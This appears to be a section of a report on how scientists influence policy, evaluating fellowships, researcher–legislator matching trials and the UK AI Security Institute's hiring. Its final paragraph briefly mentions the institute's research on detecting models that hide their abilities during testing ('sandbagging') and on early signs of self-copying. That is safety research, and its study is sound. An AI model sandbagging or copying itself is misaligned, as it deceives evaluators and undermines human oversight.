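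The objection is weaker where others can test a safeguard. When Wittmann and colleagues repaired DNA screening software, they could measure how many more dangerous sequences it caught, even though no attack had occurred. A funder could reward that kind of result without waiting for a disaster or relying on citations. Rewarding a decision not to start a line of research would be much harder.

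## Policy fellowships that place scientists in government

The Research Excellence Framework rewards universities whose research influences policy, but researchers still have to find time for policy work. A policy fellowship pays them to do that work, usually for a year or two. The best-known American programme began in 1973, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed seven fellows in congressional offices. The programme now has more than 4,000 alumni, according to AAAS's *Program History*.

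### How a fellowship works

AAAS accepts scientists with doctorates and experienced engineers with master's degrees. The process takes about ten months from the application deadline to the start of the fellowship. The US Agency for International Development's *Final Monitoring, Evaluation, and Performance Report*, which covers the 133 fellows who worked at the agency between 2018 and 2022, gives the timetable for one round. Applications closed on 1 November 2020, committees picked finalists in February and March, and finalists interviewed with government offices in April for fellowships starting in September.

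Fellows choose their own placement. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Rashada Alexander Prepares the Next Generation of Science Policy Leaders*, programme director Alexander calls this "free agency" and says it applies whoever is paying. Sponsors can't tell the fellows they fund what to work on.

Scientific societies and foundations sponsor some fellows, and host agencies pay for others. USAID paid for its fellows, a contractor employed them and arranged their security clearances, and AAAS recruited and trained them. A USAID supervisor set each fellow's tasks. Fellows wrote a plan of what they hoped to achieve, and the programme's managers visited once a year to check progress. The managers spoke to the supervisor alone, then to the supervisor and fellow together, then to the fellow alone, so that each could complain freely. They also asked the supervisor whether the fellow's scientific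 input was "evident in office work".

Fellows rarely do research. USAID's fellows ran programmes, trained staff and helped with analysis. Alexander, a chemist, spent her fellowship in the NIH office that turns laws and departmental orders into rules for research grants. She once gave a presentation there without knowing enough about the agency, whose 27 institutes and centres each have their own culture, and the audience harshly criticised it. "I went back to my desk and I cried," she recalled. She was a trained researcher speaking at a research agency, but she still needed to understand the institution. Langosco drew the same conclusion from Szilard's attempts to influence decisions about the bomb.

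### What California learned about choosing scientists

The California Council on Science & Technology, a non-profit set up at the state legislature's request, copied the AAAS model in 2009. According to a history of the programme by people involved in it (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), legislators thought scientists were arrogant and narrow-minded. Some replied, in effect, "We don't want scientists coming in to tell us what to do." The council's advisers had to find a few legislators who were willing to try hosting a fellow.

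The council also chose the wrong people at first. It selected fellows for their publications, in interviews that resembled oral exams, and some of these excellent scientists found the work hard. A legislative office needs quick answers from incomplete information, often on subjects outside the fellow's expertise. Fellows take direction from political staff and have to listen respectfully to opinions they disagree with. Over five years the council rewrote its criteria, and it now ranks them in this order:

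1. leadership potential
2. communication and collaboration
3. commitment to the programme's mission
4. ability to benefit from the fellowship
5. scientific and technical ability

Fellowships can rank scientific ability last among their selection criteria because every applicant already has an advanced degree. But this ranking favours people who would enjoy policy work. The senior AI researcher who told Nathan and Hyams that policy was "boring and distressing" would probably not apply, and might not get in. Fellowships can therefore supply governments with scientifically trained staff without changing the attitudes of the researchers who build a dangerous technology.

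Successful candidates spend a month learning how the state writes and analyses bills. Later in the year they practise dividing up a budget, tour the river delta that supplies much of California's water, and visit a prison. One former fellow said the main lesson was "you're not the decisionmaker". When the council began placing fellows in the executive branch as well, legislators worried about confidential information, because the two branches are often at odds. The council trains the two groups of fellows together but keeps their work separate.

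### Programmes for AI and biotechnology

The AAAS programme covers all of science, so only a small part of it concerns technologies that could cause a catastrophe. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows for 2025–26, of whom 38 went to Congress and 102 to the executive branch. Six of the congressional fellows belonged to an AI group, which AAAS first assembled in 2023 when legislators began to address AI. The issues AAAS names for them are privacy, intellectual property, employment and innovation.

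TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes its sixteenth group, 15 people who joined House and Senate offices in 2026 after an orientation on how Congress works. They advise on issues including AI, cybersecurity and export controls.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service focuses on emerging technology and was founded in 2022, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). Most of its early fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*. Horizon helps each fellow find a host in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank, and funds the post for one or two years. Fellows first complete ten weeks of part-time remote training, then earn from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience, according to a notice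 from Rutgers University. The top of that range is high for policy work, which may help with a problem raised in Nathan and Hyams's interviews, that technical people leave Washington for salaries in California.

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, chose its 2026 AI safety fellows from 3,700 applicants. The federation's *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) lists subjects related to catastrophic risk, such as how the government should evaluate frontier AI models before using them and how to strengthen protections against biological threats. The fellows are meant to write detailed proposals, because the federation believes people have already spent years identifying the problems.

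The figure of 3,700 applicants suggests that AI now has more volunteers than places, although applying takes little commitment and many of the applicants may not have been researchers. California's general programme, by contrast, does not get "an overwhelming number of applications".

### Fellows compared with finalists

Over 90% of Horizon Fellowship alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). This figure can't show what the fellowship achieved, because people who apply usually want such a job already.

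The best evidence on this question comes from *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025). It covers 2,141 people who reached the last stage of selection for one of four American fellowships: the Presidential Management Fellows Program, Govern For America, the Public Rights Project and Foster America. Some became fellows. The rest, called finalists in the study, either got no offer or found no placement. Both groups had wanted a fellowship and reached the last stage of selection, so they should have been similarly motivated.

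The researchers took job histories from a company that compiles public professional profiles. These covered up to ten years before each person's application and nine years after it, for 17 successive groups of applicants. The researchers then used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (fellows after − fellows before) − (finalists after − finalists before)

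In a hypothetical example, the share working in government rises from 20% to 75% among fellows and from 20% to 45% among finalists. The effect of the fellowship would be 55 − 25 = 30 percentage points. Subtracting the finalists' change removes the change that would have happened without the fellowship, if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

In the real estimate, fellows were also 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to work in federal, state or local government in the year after the fellowship. So of every 20 fellows, about six more work in government that year than otherwise would have. The gap then shrinks but stays statistically significant for at least eight years from the start of the fellowship, which for a two-year placement means at least six years after it ends.

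If Horizon had the same effect, about 18 of 20 alumni would hold policy jobs, and about 12 of them would have found one without the fellowship, so the fellowship would have added about six people. The comparison is rough, because Horizon also counts jobs outside government. Twenty one-year fellowships at $100,000 each would cost $2 million in salaries, or about $330,000 for each extra person in government a year later. The hosts would also have had a year's work from all 20 fellows.

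Finalists were no less likely than fellows to have a job. They were 12 percentage points more likely to work in education or academia, 7 points more likely to work in professional services such as consulting, and 6 points more likely to work in other private companies.

### Why fellowships might have this effect

Linos and colleagues could not identify the cause. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Linos suggested that "the problem isn't motivation; it's access". Federal hiring takes 98 days on average, more than twice as long as in the private sector, and candidates often have to apply separately for dozens of posts. Fellowship candidates submit one application, and in some programmes the host agency can hire a fellow directly at the end. Fellows also join a group of peers, which may encourage them to stay.

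If fellowships work mostly because they make hiring simpler, governments could get much of the same benefit by improving their ordinary recruitment, or by hiring researchers directly, as the UK AI Security Institute does.

The estimate may be too high. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in recent years federal agencies commonly hired only about half of the Presidential Management finalists. Agencies presumably chose the ones they liked best, who would also have had a better chance of getting an ordinary government job. The method accounts for differences that already showed in people's careers, but it can't fully remove those that matter only when people apply. The finalists were a strong group, though, since the programme chose only 825 of 7,193 applicants in 2024, or about 11%, according to Syracuse University's *Maxwell Students, Alumni Named Finalists for the 2024 Presidential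 Management Fellows Program* (2024).

A bigger limitation here is that none of the four programmes was for scientists. Foster America, for example, deals with child welfare. The effect could be smaller for scientists, because they may have a laboratory to return to and a well-paid alternative in industry. It could also be larger, because few scientists would know how to get a government job without help.

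Of the finalists who did not receive a fellowship, 57% later worked in government at some point. Missing out may have delayed or shortened these people's time in government, but it did not prevent it. The scientists who matter most for catastrophic risk may be different, since many of them have never thought of working in government.

### Employment is not influence

AAAS, California and Horizon report figures on their alumni's careers, though each programme counts something different. These figures don't measure the fellows' effect on policy, because a former fellow can work in government for eight years without changing any.

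| Programme | Where alumni work |
|---|---|
| AAAS | 40% to 50% stay in government, at any level |
| California | 84% have policy-related careers, including 36% in state government |
| Horizon | Over 90% have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government |

AAAS looks least successful only because it uses the narrowest definition. California would score 36% by a similar definition, although that figure leaves out any alumni in federal or local government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reported that all of Horizon's former fellows, then a smaller group, had stayed in policy or public service.

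California has also tried to measure influence. For the programme's first ten years, outside consultants interviewed fellows and legislative staff to find out whether technical advice had affected which bills passed. In a survey of 67 former fellows, 89% said their office had changed course after they corrected a technical misunderstanding, and 56% said this happened weekly or monthly. Sam Blakeslee, a state senator, said fellows could recognise when lobbyists were misusing poor science.

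These answers are more informative than job titles because they describe something a fellow did. But they come from the fellows, who may overestimate their own importance, and "changed course" could mean anything from dropping a bill to rewording a briefing. Legislators who praise the programme may also be biased, since it gives them a free member of staff. A stronger test would compare the bills of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that wanted a fellow but didn't get one.

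Other programmes' surveys have the same weakness. On its alumni website, AAAS reports that 76% went on advocating for specific policies and 88% made lasting professional connections. UKRI (2024), the British research funder, published an early evaluation that called one of its policy fellowships "very successful", based partly on interviews with 18 of the 24 fellows. All 18 said they had enjoyed the experience and learned a great deal. Enjoyment matters for recruitment, but it doesn't show whether hosts used the fellows' advice.

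Even when an office listens to a fellow, the fellow's work may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The clearest exception among the published examples is a Horizon fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls. The fellow studied whether those controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology. The research suited the fellow's expertise and the bureau's powers, but that alone doesn't show that the bureau changed a rule.

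### The 2025 cuts

In early 2025, President Trump issued an executive order ending the Presidential Management Fellows Program, one of the four programmes that Linos and colleagues studied. The government had created it in 1978 to bring people with advanced degrees into the civil service. Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025) reports that hundreds of fellows lost their jobs or went on administrative leave. Linos told Harvard Kennedy School that closing the programme could also discourage future applicants for years by making government look like an unreliable employer.

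The AAAS programme survived, though Alexander wrote in a spring 2025 newsletter (AAAS, 2025) that the upheaval was affecting current fellows, the incoming group and alumni. The 2025–26 class had 148 fellows, compared with the 281 that AAAS gives for the previous class. The true fall may have been modest, because the larger figure probably includes people in their second year, and in 2024 Alexander put the usual intake at 150 to 200 new fellows. USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025, is not among the agencies listed in AAAS's *STPF Program Managers* for 2026–27.

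Fellowships are too small to quickly replace the permanent scientific staff the US government has recently lost. Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* counts 10,109 federal employees with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health who left between December 2024 and the end of 2025. That is more than twice the number of people who have held an AAAS fellowship since 1973. At 148 fellows a year, replacing them would take 68 years, even if every fellow stayed in government.

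APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reports staff losses since January 2025 of over 30% at the National Science Foundation, around 20% at NIH and 15% at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared with about 10% across the federal civilian workforce. NIST now has to verify DNA-screening software and test suppliers. Staff shortages make fellows more useful to an office, but also leave fewer experienced people to supervise them and fewer permanent jobs when their fellowships end.

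AAAS responded by looking for placements outside government. In mid-2025 it invited private organisations to join a pilot, according to a later AAAS newsletter (2025), and six fellows took part in 2025–26. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) advertised posts in non-profits, think tanks and the private sector for the next round.

These posts keep scientists in policy work while government jobs are scarce, and a fellow at a think tank can publish criticism that a civil servant could not. But the fellow loses the daily contact with officials that taught Alexander how her agency worked. Placement in a company has another drawback, because the company may profit from the policies the fellow works on.

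### The dispute over who pays

Privately funded fellowships can draw accusations that donors are buying influence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation. His three main allies on the subject each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related issue, according to Fortune (2023). Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

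The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI, wanted the government to license AI developers because only large companies, including some with ties to the funder, could afford to comply. The right-wing magazine The New American repeated her accusation in *Big money AI tech network has tentacles throughout Washington*.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later criticized Horizon from the right. It reports that Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and that Good Ventures, another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Many effective altruists support limiting exports of advanced chips to China, and two of Horizon's published profiles describe fellows who worked on such limits. Tim Stretton of the Project on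 Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it "a conflict of interest" for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have a stake.

Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and does not screen applicants for ideology, and that the host organisation decides what a fellow does. It also said that its donors have a wide range of political views. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that the foundation had any say in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said that Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to the foundation only until they could set up an organisation to pay the fellows directly. The practice is legal, and the Examiner cites a 1970 law that allows non-profits to pay people who work in government.

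The Examiner's evidence for influence is weak. One of its two examples worked at the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose job includes export controls. The Examiner also notes that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, and Banks could have had his own reasons for introducing it. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. Stretton described the fellows as the AI industry's staff, but limits on chip exports reduce chipmakers' sales.

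Horizon's reply doesn't fully answer the charge, because a donor can have influence without giving instructions. Paying for fellows who know about AI makes it easier for an office to work on AI than on a subject for which nobody offers free staff. People already worried about AI may also be more likely to apply, even if Horizon never asks their opinions. The Examiner quotes an anonymous source close to Horizon who says that fellows disagree about effective altruism and export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments. Such disagreement makes a coordinated campaign less likely, but it doesn't change the choice of subject. A fellow who passed off a donor's preference as a technical finding would be what Pielke calls a stealth issue advocate, and the office might not notice.

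The same objection applies in principle to AAAS. Its sponsors include scientific societies, whose members depend on federal research money, and some of its fellows work for the legislators who vote on that money. But AAAS has about 30 partner societies, while Horizon relies more on a few large donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, and the Good Ventures grant makes up 39% of that.

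The connection has since become more of a political liability. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes attacks on the movement by Trump officials in September 2026. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Horizon lists the same department among its alumni's employers. An office that wants technical help may now hesitate to accept a fellow because of who funds the fellowship, however good the fellow's advice is.

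Public funding would avoid the problem of private donors, but a government can withdraw it, as the president did when he ended the Presidential Management Fellows Program with a single order. In California, an endowment has made part of the state's programme more secure. The state gave the programme $31.5 million between 2019 and 2023, mainly because it had a budget surplus, and the endowment reached its $30 million target. The endowment pays for up to ten fellows a year indefinitely, so those places no longer depend on a donor's interests or an annual budget. The other five to seven places still rely mostly on private donors.

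## Matching researchers with legislators: two randomised trials

A policy fellowship takes a scientist away from research for a year or more, and few offices get a fellow. The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, run and tested by a team at Pennsylvania State University (Penn State), takes much less of each scientist's time. Researchers keep their jobs, and the programme's staff introduce them to legislators already working on their subject. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with ten congressional offices in which about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours in total answering requests. Serving one office cost about $1,600, so the $100,000 that might pay a fellow for a year would cover about 60 offices.

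### How the matching works

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, describe seven steps:

1. Staff ask a legislator's office about its policy goals for the session.
2. They recruit researchers with relevant expertise and record what each one knows about.
3. They train the researchers to work with legislators.
4. They interview the office again to find out what it needs soon.
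5. They arrange a meeting between the office's staff and a few matched researchers.
6. Straight after the meeting, they settle the next steps, a timetable and who will follow up.
7. The researchers answer further requests, for example by summarising studies, testifying at a hearing or commenting on a draft bill.

Guillot-Wright and Oliver observed the programme and interviewed participants for *Improving the Influence of Evidence in Policy Creation*. They report that the training began as six online sessions. Researchers learned how Congress makes laws, practised meetings through role play, and were taught to avoid lobbying. In US federal law, lobbying means asking an official to take a particular position on a particular bill. A researcher can therefore explain the evidence behind a bill but should not ask anyone to vote for it. The researchers are meant to act as honest brokers, in Pielke's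 sense.

Legislators use evidence conceptually when it changes how they think about a problem, instrumentally when it directly informs a decision, and tactically when they cite it to defend or attack a proposal they have already taken a side on.

In one study, AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins got past DNA-screening software. A legislator who learns from it that screening can miss disguised toxins has used it conceptually. If the legislator then relies on the results to decide how the government should test the software, that use is instrumental. A senator who already wanted mandatory screening and quotes the study in a speech has used it tactically, even if the quotation is accurate, because the research has not changed the senator's mind. Crowley and colleagues note that fear of tactical use makes some researchers hesitant to deal with policymakers at all.

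### The trial in Congress

The trial began in 2019 and dealt with child and family policy. Ninety-six congressional offices and 226 researchers agreed to take part. Crowley and colleagues randomly assigned each office and each researcher to the programme or a control group. Control offices received publicly available research material, and control researchers received a standard training course on policy engagement. Office staff answered a survey at the start and again about six months later. The team also read the bills the offices introduced in the first six months.

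| Outcome | Matched offices compared with control offices |
|---|---|
| Value placed on conceptual use | 7% higher |
| Value placed on instrumental use | No significant difference |
| Value placed on tactical use | No significant difference |
| Introduced any child and family bill | No significant difference |
| Introduced such a bill with research language | 23% more offices |
| Introduced such a bill without research language | 21% fewer offices |

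The two groups had not differed in these bills during the six months before the trial, so the programme probably caused the later difference. Matched offices were no more likely to write a bill about children and families, which fits the programme's aim of helping legislators with work they had already planned.

The trial counted offices that introduced at least one bill referring to research, but people sometimes misquote the main result as a count of bills. Scott (2024), for example, writes in *Connecting Legislators and Researchers, Leads to Policies Based on Scientific Evidence* that matched legislators introduced 23% more such bills. The published percentages imply an analysis of 92 offices, 60 of which introduced at least one. Assuming the two groups were equal in size, about 77% of matched offices and 54% of the others did so if the 23% is a difference in percentage points, or about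 72% and 58% if it is a ratio. The effect therefore amounts to between six and eleven offices.

The definition of research language was also broad. A bill counted if it referred to scientific evidence, reported statistical results or called for a new study, so a bill that ordered a study could count the same as one that funded a programme already shown to work. Of the 405 child and family bills, 108 met this definition.

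Better wording might still help a bill succeed. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, *Issues in Science and Technology*) cites a review of 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health. Bills that explicitly referred to scientific evidence were more than three times as likely to become law. This is only a correlation, though, and an experienced sponsor with a large staff may be more likely both to cite research and to get a bill passed.

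The team's best example of influence on a law is the renewal of the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act. As Congress prepared to renew it, programme staff asked the responsible committees what they wanted to know. Researchers then wrote a brief and spoke at events in both chambers, and one of them testified before a House subcommittee. A Senate committee asked the researchers to comment on the proposed text. In May 2019 the House passed the bill with what Scott, Crowley and colleagues call a historic increase in funding for prevention. The researchers had access to the people writing the bill, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether the House would have approved the increase anyway.

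### Why supported researchers stayed involved

The results for researchers are more relevant to why scientists avoid policy. During the trial, researchers in the control group became less involved with policymakers. They also reported knowing less about the lobbying rules and seeing less benefit to their own research from policy work. Researchers in the programme reported more knowledge and more benefit, and their involvement did not fall significantly. Crowley and Scott add that the difference in involvement between the groups was itself statistically significant.

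Many of the researchers felt at the time that science was under attack, and Crowley and colleagues think this explains why the control group withdrew. Ordinary training did not prevent the withdrawal. The programme probably succeeded because its staff took over work that researchers have little time for, such as finding an interested office, arranging a meeting and working out what the office wanted.

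The training itself may have contributed little. Guillot-Wright and Oliver report that the programme replaced its live online sessions with recorded videos, and one staff member said most researchers did not watch them. Participants found the preparation session just before their meetings more useful. One researcher felt less nervous because she knew the staff would introduce everyone and steer the conversation back if it went off track.

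The trial doesn't show that researchers would stay involved without this help. Some of their involvement may just have been meetings that the programme arranged. One participant felt she had a relationship with the programme's staff but wasn't confident about sending material to the congressional office herself.

Everyone in the trial had also volunteered, so it offers no evidence on people who find policy boring. Scott, Crowley and colleagues studied recruitment separately in 23 quick experiments, mostly on the wording of emails and the design of an online platform. Emails that stressed the benefits of joining, or played down the time it would take, did not raise enrolment and may have put people off. Invitations from colleagues in the same field worked better than those from the programme. A message containing the word "recognition" got six times as many clicks as the alternative. Researchers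 cared little for digital badges but liked a formal award they could list on a CV. This fits the surveys in which scientists named lack of recognition as a barrier.

### What happened in the meetings

Guillot-Wright and Oliver observed 24 meetings and interviewed 17 people from the policy side, 23 researchers and 5 programme staff. Both are co-authors of the trial but did not help design or run the programme. Most participants liked the programme. Congressional staff were glad to get paywalled articles, and researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much the congressional staff knew.

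The meetings were often disorganised. Some congressional staff felt overwhelmed meeting so many researchers at once, and some confused the programme with the Congressional Research Service, which already answers legislators' questions. One researcher had seven days' notice of a trip to Washington for meetings that did not seem urgent. Others never found out whether anyone had used their work, and one wondered whether it "disappears into the ether of the Hill".

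The programme was meant to create lasting relationships between researchers and legislators, but Guillot-Wright and Oliver found no evidence that it did. Instead, the offices formed relationships with the programme's staff, who increasingly collected the research and passed it on. This may suit a busy office, which would rather call one person than keep in touch with dozens of academics. It also gives that person a lot of influence over which research the office sees.

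Guillot-Wright and Oliver also concluded that congressional staff had not changed their attitudes to evidence, whereas the trial's survey found a 7% rise in the value staff placed on conceptual use. Both findings could be right. If control offices scored about 4 on the survey's five-point scale, a 7% difference would be less than a third of a point. Interviewers could easily miss a change that small, and it would probably have little effect.

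### Emails to state legislators

Covid-19 stopped most face-to-face meetings, so the team tested a cheaper approach called SCOPE. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, randomly assigned 3,034 state legislators on health committees to receive emailed research summaries and 1,016 to receive nothing. The team made the control group smaller because it seemed unethical to withhold information from more people than the statistical analysis required.

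Treated legislators and their staff received up to 75 emails over about a year. Each came in a researcher's name, with a link to a short fact sheet and an offer to answer questions. The subjects included mask wearing, drug use and violence during the pandemic. Each fact sheet led to about two real exchanges, such as a meeting or an invitation to testify. Just over 65 fact sheets therefore produced about 130 exchanges among more than 3,000 legislators, so most legislators must have had no contact beyond the emails.

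The team then used software to search the legislators' social media posts about Covid-19 for some 200 phrases associated with research. Treated legislators published 24% more posts containing such phrases (95% confidence interval 4% to 48%), an estimated 789 extra posts over sixteen months, or about one for every four treated legislators. About 70% of all the legislators published no such posts, and the emails had no clear effect on whether a legislator published any. The emails seem mainly to have increased the number of such posts from legislators who already wrote them.

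Posts that mentioned data or statistical analysis rose by 67%, and posts that used research concepts such as "risk factors" rose by 28%. Posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by an estimated 69% (a ratio of 0.31), although the paper's abstract gives 31%. Scott, Collier and colleagues suggest that treated legislators may have felt enough research already existed, or control legislators may have wanted more of it to resolve conflicting claims.

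The software could not assess a post's accuracy, so a legislator who wrote that "data shows" masks are useless against Covid-19 would presumably have counted as using research. One advantage of the measure over a survey is that legislators could not improve their score by telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Neither result seems to have been independently replicated yet. Collaborators in Texas adapted the matching programme for their state legislature, at first with about 20 legislators. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes the adaptation and how much the researchers knew about policy at the start. *Preparing public health researchers to interact with state-level legislators* evaluates the researchers' training. This work shows that another team can run the programme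 in a different legislature, but not that it has the same effect there.

Penn State University plans a stronger test, *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use*, a registered randomised trial of the matching programme in 30 states. According to its registry entry, the team expects to enrol 300 state officials, survey them at three points and examine whether legislators use more research in legislation. The trial could show whether the congressional result depended on a few unusual offices. But the same university is running it, and it again concerns a social problem on which researchers have plenty of evidence.

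### How few schemes anyone has tested

Despite these weaknesses, the two trials are far better evidence than exists for most efforts to connect researchers with policymakers. Oliver, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *What works to promote research-policy engagement?*, searched for such efforts, mainly in Britain, and found 1,923 activities run by 513 organisations. About 6% had a public evaluation. Nine of the 253 activities that build researchers' policy skills had one, and none of the 58 prizes and other rewards for impact did.

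Most of the evaluations came from the organisations themselves or from people who had worked on the project. Oliver and colleagues found no robust evaluation that convincingly showed an effect on decision-makers' use of evidence or on society. They finished collecting data in December 2020, before the results of the Congress trial came out. They warn that a lack of evaluations doesn't prove the activities useless, since many have goals, such as "research impact", that are too vague for anyone to tell whether they were met.

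Untested schemes can also do harm, because every new scheme competes for policymakers' limited time. An official who has sat through a pointless meeting may refuse to see the next researcher, even one with something important to say. Oliver and colleagues call the overall picture "busy rather than effective".

A more recent English programme, which offered fellowships, small grants, training and events between 2021 and 2024, had the same difficulty in showing results. Mäkelä, Boaz and Oliver (2025), in *The Capabilities in Academic Policy Engagement (CAPE) programme in England*, interviewed 129 people and surveyed 42. Of those surveyed, 17 said their work had informed a decision or policy, but the evaluators found no evidence of an effect on policy. People with the most experience of policy work tended to benefit most, and 86% of those surveyed already had some. The programme therefore did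 little to draw in scientists who had stayed away.

### Would matching work for catastrophic risk?

The matching programme begins by asking legislators what they are working on, which is a problem for risks they have never heard of. An office drafting a bill on DNA synthesis or AI could ask for help, but in 2022 no office would have asked about mirror bacteria, because only a few specialists knew they might be dangerous. Someone has to warn of such a risk before matching can help, and by then the technology may be harder to steer. The programme's staff could suggest subjects themselves, but they would then be setting the agenda and would look more like advocates.

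Finding enough experts could also be difficult. In *Capital Building in black & white*, Crowley and Scott recall that requests often exceeded the number of researchers free to answer them, even in a field as large as child and family policy. One request arrived the day before Thanksgiving and needed an answer within 48 hours. Far fewer people work on the risks of mirror life. AI has many more researchers, but much of the knowledge about frontier models is held inside the companies that build them. According to Scott, policymakers generally trust university researchers because they seem more impartial than lobbyists and interest groups. Employees of AI companies would not have that advantage.

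The volunteers might differ too. Most of the AI researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed were men, compared with only 14% of the researchers in the Congress trial, many of whom already studied problems that governments try to solve. A programme that keeps such people involved might do less for someone with an engineering mindset. But its specific question, deadline and short commitment may appeal to that person more than a year in a government office.

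Choosing whom to match is harder when experts disagree about how great the danger is. An office that asked about gain-of-function research in 2014 would have heard different accounts from Marc Lipsitch and a member of Scientists for Science. If the programme sent only one of them, its choice would largely determine the advice. Sending both would be fairer, but congressional staff already complained about crowded meetings.

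Conceptual use was the only kind that offices came to value more, and it is probably the most useful kind for an unfamiliar hazard. A legislator who has never thought about engineered viruses needs to understand the problem before choosing a rule. But SCOPE's apparent side effect, a loss of interest in new research, would be unwelcome here. With mirror life, for example, some of the most important experiments on immunity have not been done, and legislators who had lost interest would be less likely to fund them.

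Both trials offer good evidence of participation and some evidence of a change in what legislators write, but neither measured whether children were safer or fewer people caught Covid-19. Researchers can sometimes measure such outcomes. Crowley and Scott's article describes PROSPER, a programme that brought together schools, police and parents to choose tested ways of preventing drug use. Later studies found that it reduced drug misuse among young people. Researchers could measure this effect because drug misuse is common, unlike global catastrophes.

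A trial on catastrophic risk would need a different measure. For a bill on DNA screening, independent experts who didn't know which offices had received help could judge whether the text covers privately funded customers and requires tests of the screening software. Their judgments would reflect a reduction in risk much better than counts of research phrases do. Few members of Congress write such bills in one session, so the trial would probably have to include state legislatures or run for several years.

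## The UK AI Security Institute: hiring researchers into government

A matching programme can't give its volunteers access to an AI company's unreleased models. The British government decided to hire its own AI researchers to test the models. In June 2023 it launched the Frontier AI Taskforce, which soon had 14 researchers, according to a parliamentary answer republished on the website Parallel Parliament.

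The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the name suited its work on risks such as AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The institute is part of a government department. It does research and gives advice but doesn't regulate anyone.

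### Hiring without open competition

By law, British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. But according to Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025), ministers can bring in specialists for up to two years without a competition to meet an urgent need, if the Civil Service Commission agrees.

The institute wanted exceptions mainly because competitions are slow. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), leading AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

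The commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let the institute hire a small number of people without a competition, as long as the jobs and the selection process stayed within agreed limits. Candidates still had several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report regularly on its appointments. When the commission was satisfied with the results, it raised the department's allowance, and it has since extended the approach to other organisations.

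Few people were appointed by exception at first. DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* gives a total of three civil servants for the whole department in August 2024, and notes that many of the department's recent exceptions were technical staff for the institute. By 2025 the institute was filling senior posts by exception. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing, on a 24-month appointment, and its head of alignment.

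Skipping open competition also removes a protection against favouritism. The commission publishes senior appointments every six months, so outsiders can see who got the jobs. But the list leaves out people whose names the government withholds for confidentiality, and a security body may employ more such people than most public bodies do.

Short appointments also make it harder to keep experience. If everyone at the institute had a two-year appointment, it would have to replace or reappoint about half its staff every year. The true figure is probably lower, because the exceptions are only one of the institute's hiring routes. An official turnover figure on Parallel Parliament covers the whole of DSIT, which had about 100 joiners and 30 leavers on its payroll in 2023–24, so it is a poor guide to turnover at the institute. The institute's leadership has changed quickly, with Adam Beaumont as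 director in December 2025 and Henry de Zoete by September 2026.

### Why researchers join

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute pays less than the private sector, so it has to offer researchers something besides higher pay.

The institute attracts researchers partly because it hires them to do little besides research, whereas fellows in government rarely do any. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a test for early signs that a model can copy itself, and methods for detecting "sandbagging", in which a model hides its abilities during testing. Such problems would probably suit an engineering-minded person who would hate drafting briefings for a legislator.

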